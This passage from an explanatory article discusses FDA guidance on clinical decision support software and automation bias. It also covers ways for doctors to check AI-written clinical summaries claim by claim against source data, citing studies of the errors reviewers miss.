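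The FDA also warns of *automation bias*, people's tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, which can lead them to follow bad advice or to do nothing because no alert went off. The FDA considers the risk greater in urgent situations, and doesn't accept that a professional has time to review the basis of a time-critical recommendation. For example, it plans to enforce device rules for software that predicts an event in the next 24 hours, but not for certain software that estimates a patient's future risk of heart disease. A kidney alert that calls for action within hours would probably count as a device, even with a good explanation. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical".

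The exemption doesn't cover software for patients. Software that gives them recommendations about their care meets the definition of a device, although the FDA may leave low-risk products unregulated under its other policies. Covington criticises the guidance for not addressing consumer tools or AI. A patient using a chatbot at home may have no professional to review its answers.

### Putting the source next to each claim

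A better review would make the doctor compare statements with data instead of judging whether a paragraph sounds right. Software would split the text into claims and show the source next to each one. For the faulty kidney text, the doctor would see this:

| Claim | Source | Doctor's decision |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is 71 | Age: 71 years | Keep |
| Age is the main reason | Age +0.40, creatinine +0.90 | Correct |
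| Creatinine is 1.2 | 2.1 mg/dL, this admission | Correct |
| Creatinine raised the risk | +0.90 | Keep |
| Blood pressure raised the risk | −0.30 | Correct |
| The patient is male | None found | Confirm or delete |
| *Not mentioned* | Statin use −0.20, predicted risk 33%, baseline 18% | Add if needed |

The last row covers omissions. Expanded abbreviations should appear with the original letters and the sentence they came from, so that the doctor can see "ARF" next to "acute respiratory failure". Warnings about missing or unusual data should appear before the narrative. Lukassen and colleagues suggest this order because fluent text could otherwise make the warnings easy to miss.

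Checking the source record can expose a plausible but unsupported explanation. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* describes an AI summary of a simulated British-style primary care record. The summary said that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medicine "due to worsening control", a common reason that few readers would question. A clinician who checked the full record found instead that the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and that nobody had yet repeated the blood test.

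There is little evidence for the procedure as a whole. After the New York study of discharge summaries, NYU Langone linked every fact in its AI summaries to the source, according to Becker's Hospital Review, but a link helps only if the doctor opens it. Reviews were faster in the pilot study of linked heart failure summaries, which is encouraging but doesn't show that doctors would catch more errors. Links might even make some readers less careful, much as in the energy study, where narratives about the wrong week raised confidence.

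Time also limits how much people can check. VeriFact's clinicians took almost two and a half minutes per statement, and at that pace a hospital summary with 60 claims would take well over two hours. Showing the relevant passage next to each claim should make this much faster, and automated checks can put the doubtful claims first. Even so, a full review is realistic mainly for short texts, such as the explanation of one risk score.

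A second reviewer would help with some errors more than others. If two doctors worked independently, with the detection rates from the children's emergency trial, both would miss an unsupported addition about 3% of the time (0.18 × 0.18) and a wrong expansion about 53% of the time (0.73 × 0.73). The real figures would probably be higher, because wording that misleads one doctor is likely to mislead another.

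Hospitals can measure how well their reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in test drafts and counting how many of each kind remain after review. Yesil also recommends comparing unedited drafts with the final records. If doctors still miss most of the wrong expansions when they can see the original letters, the hospital should stop the language model from expanding abbreviations.
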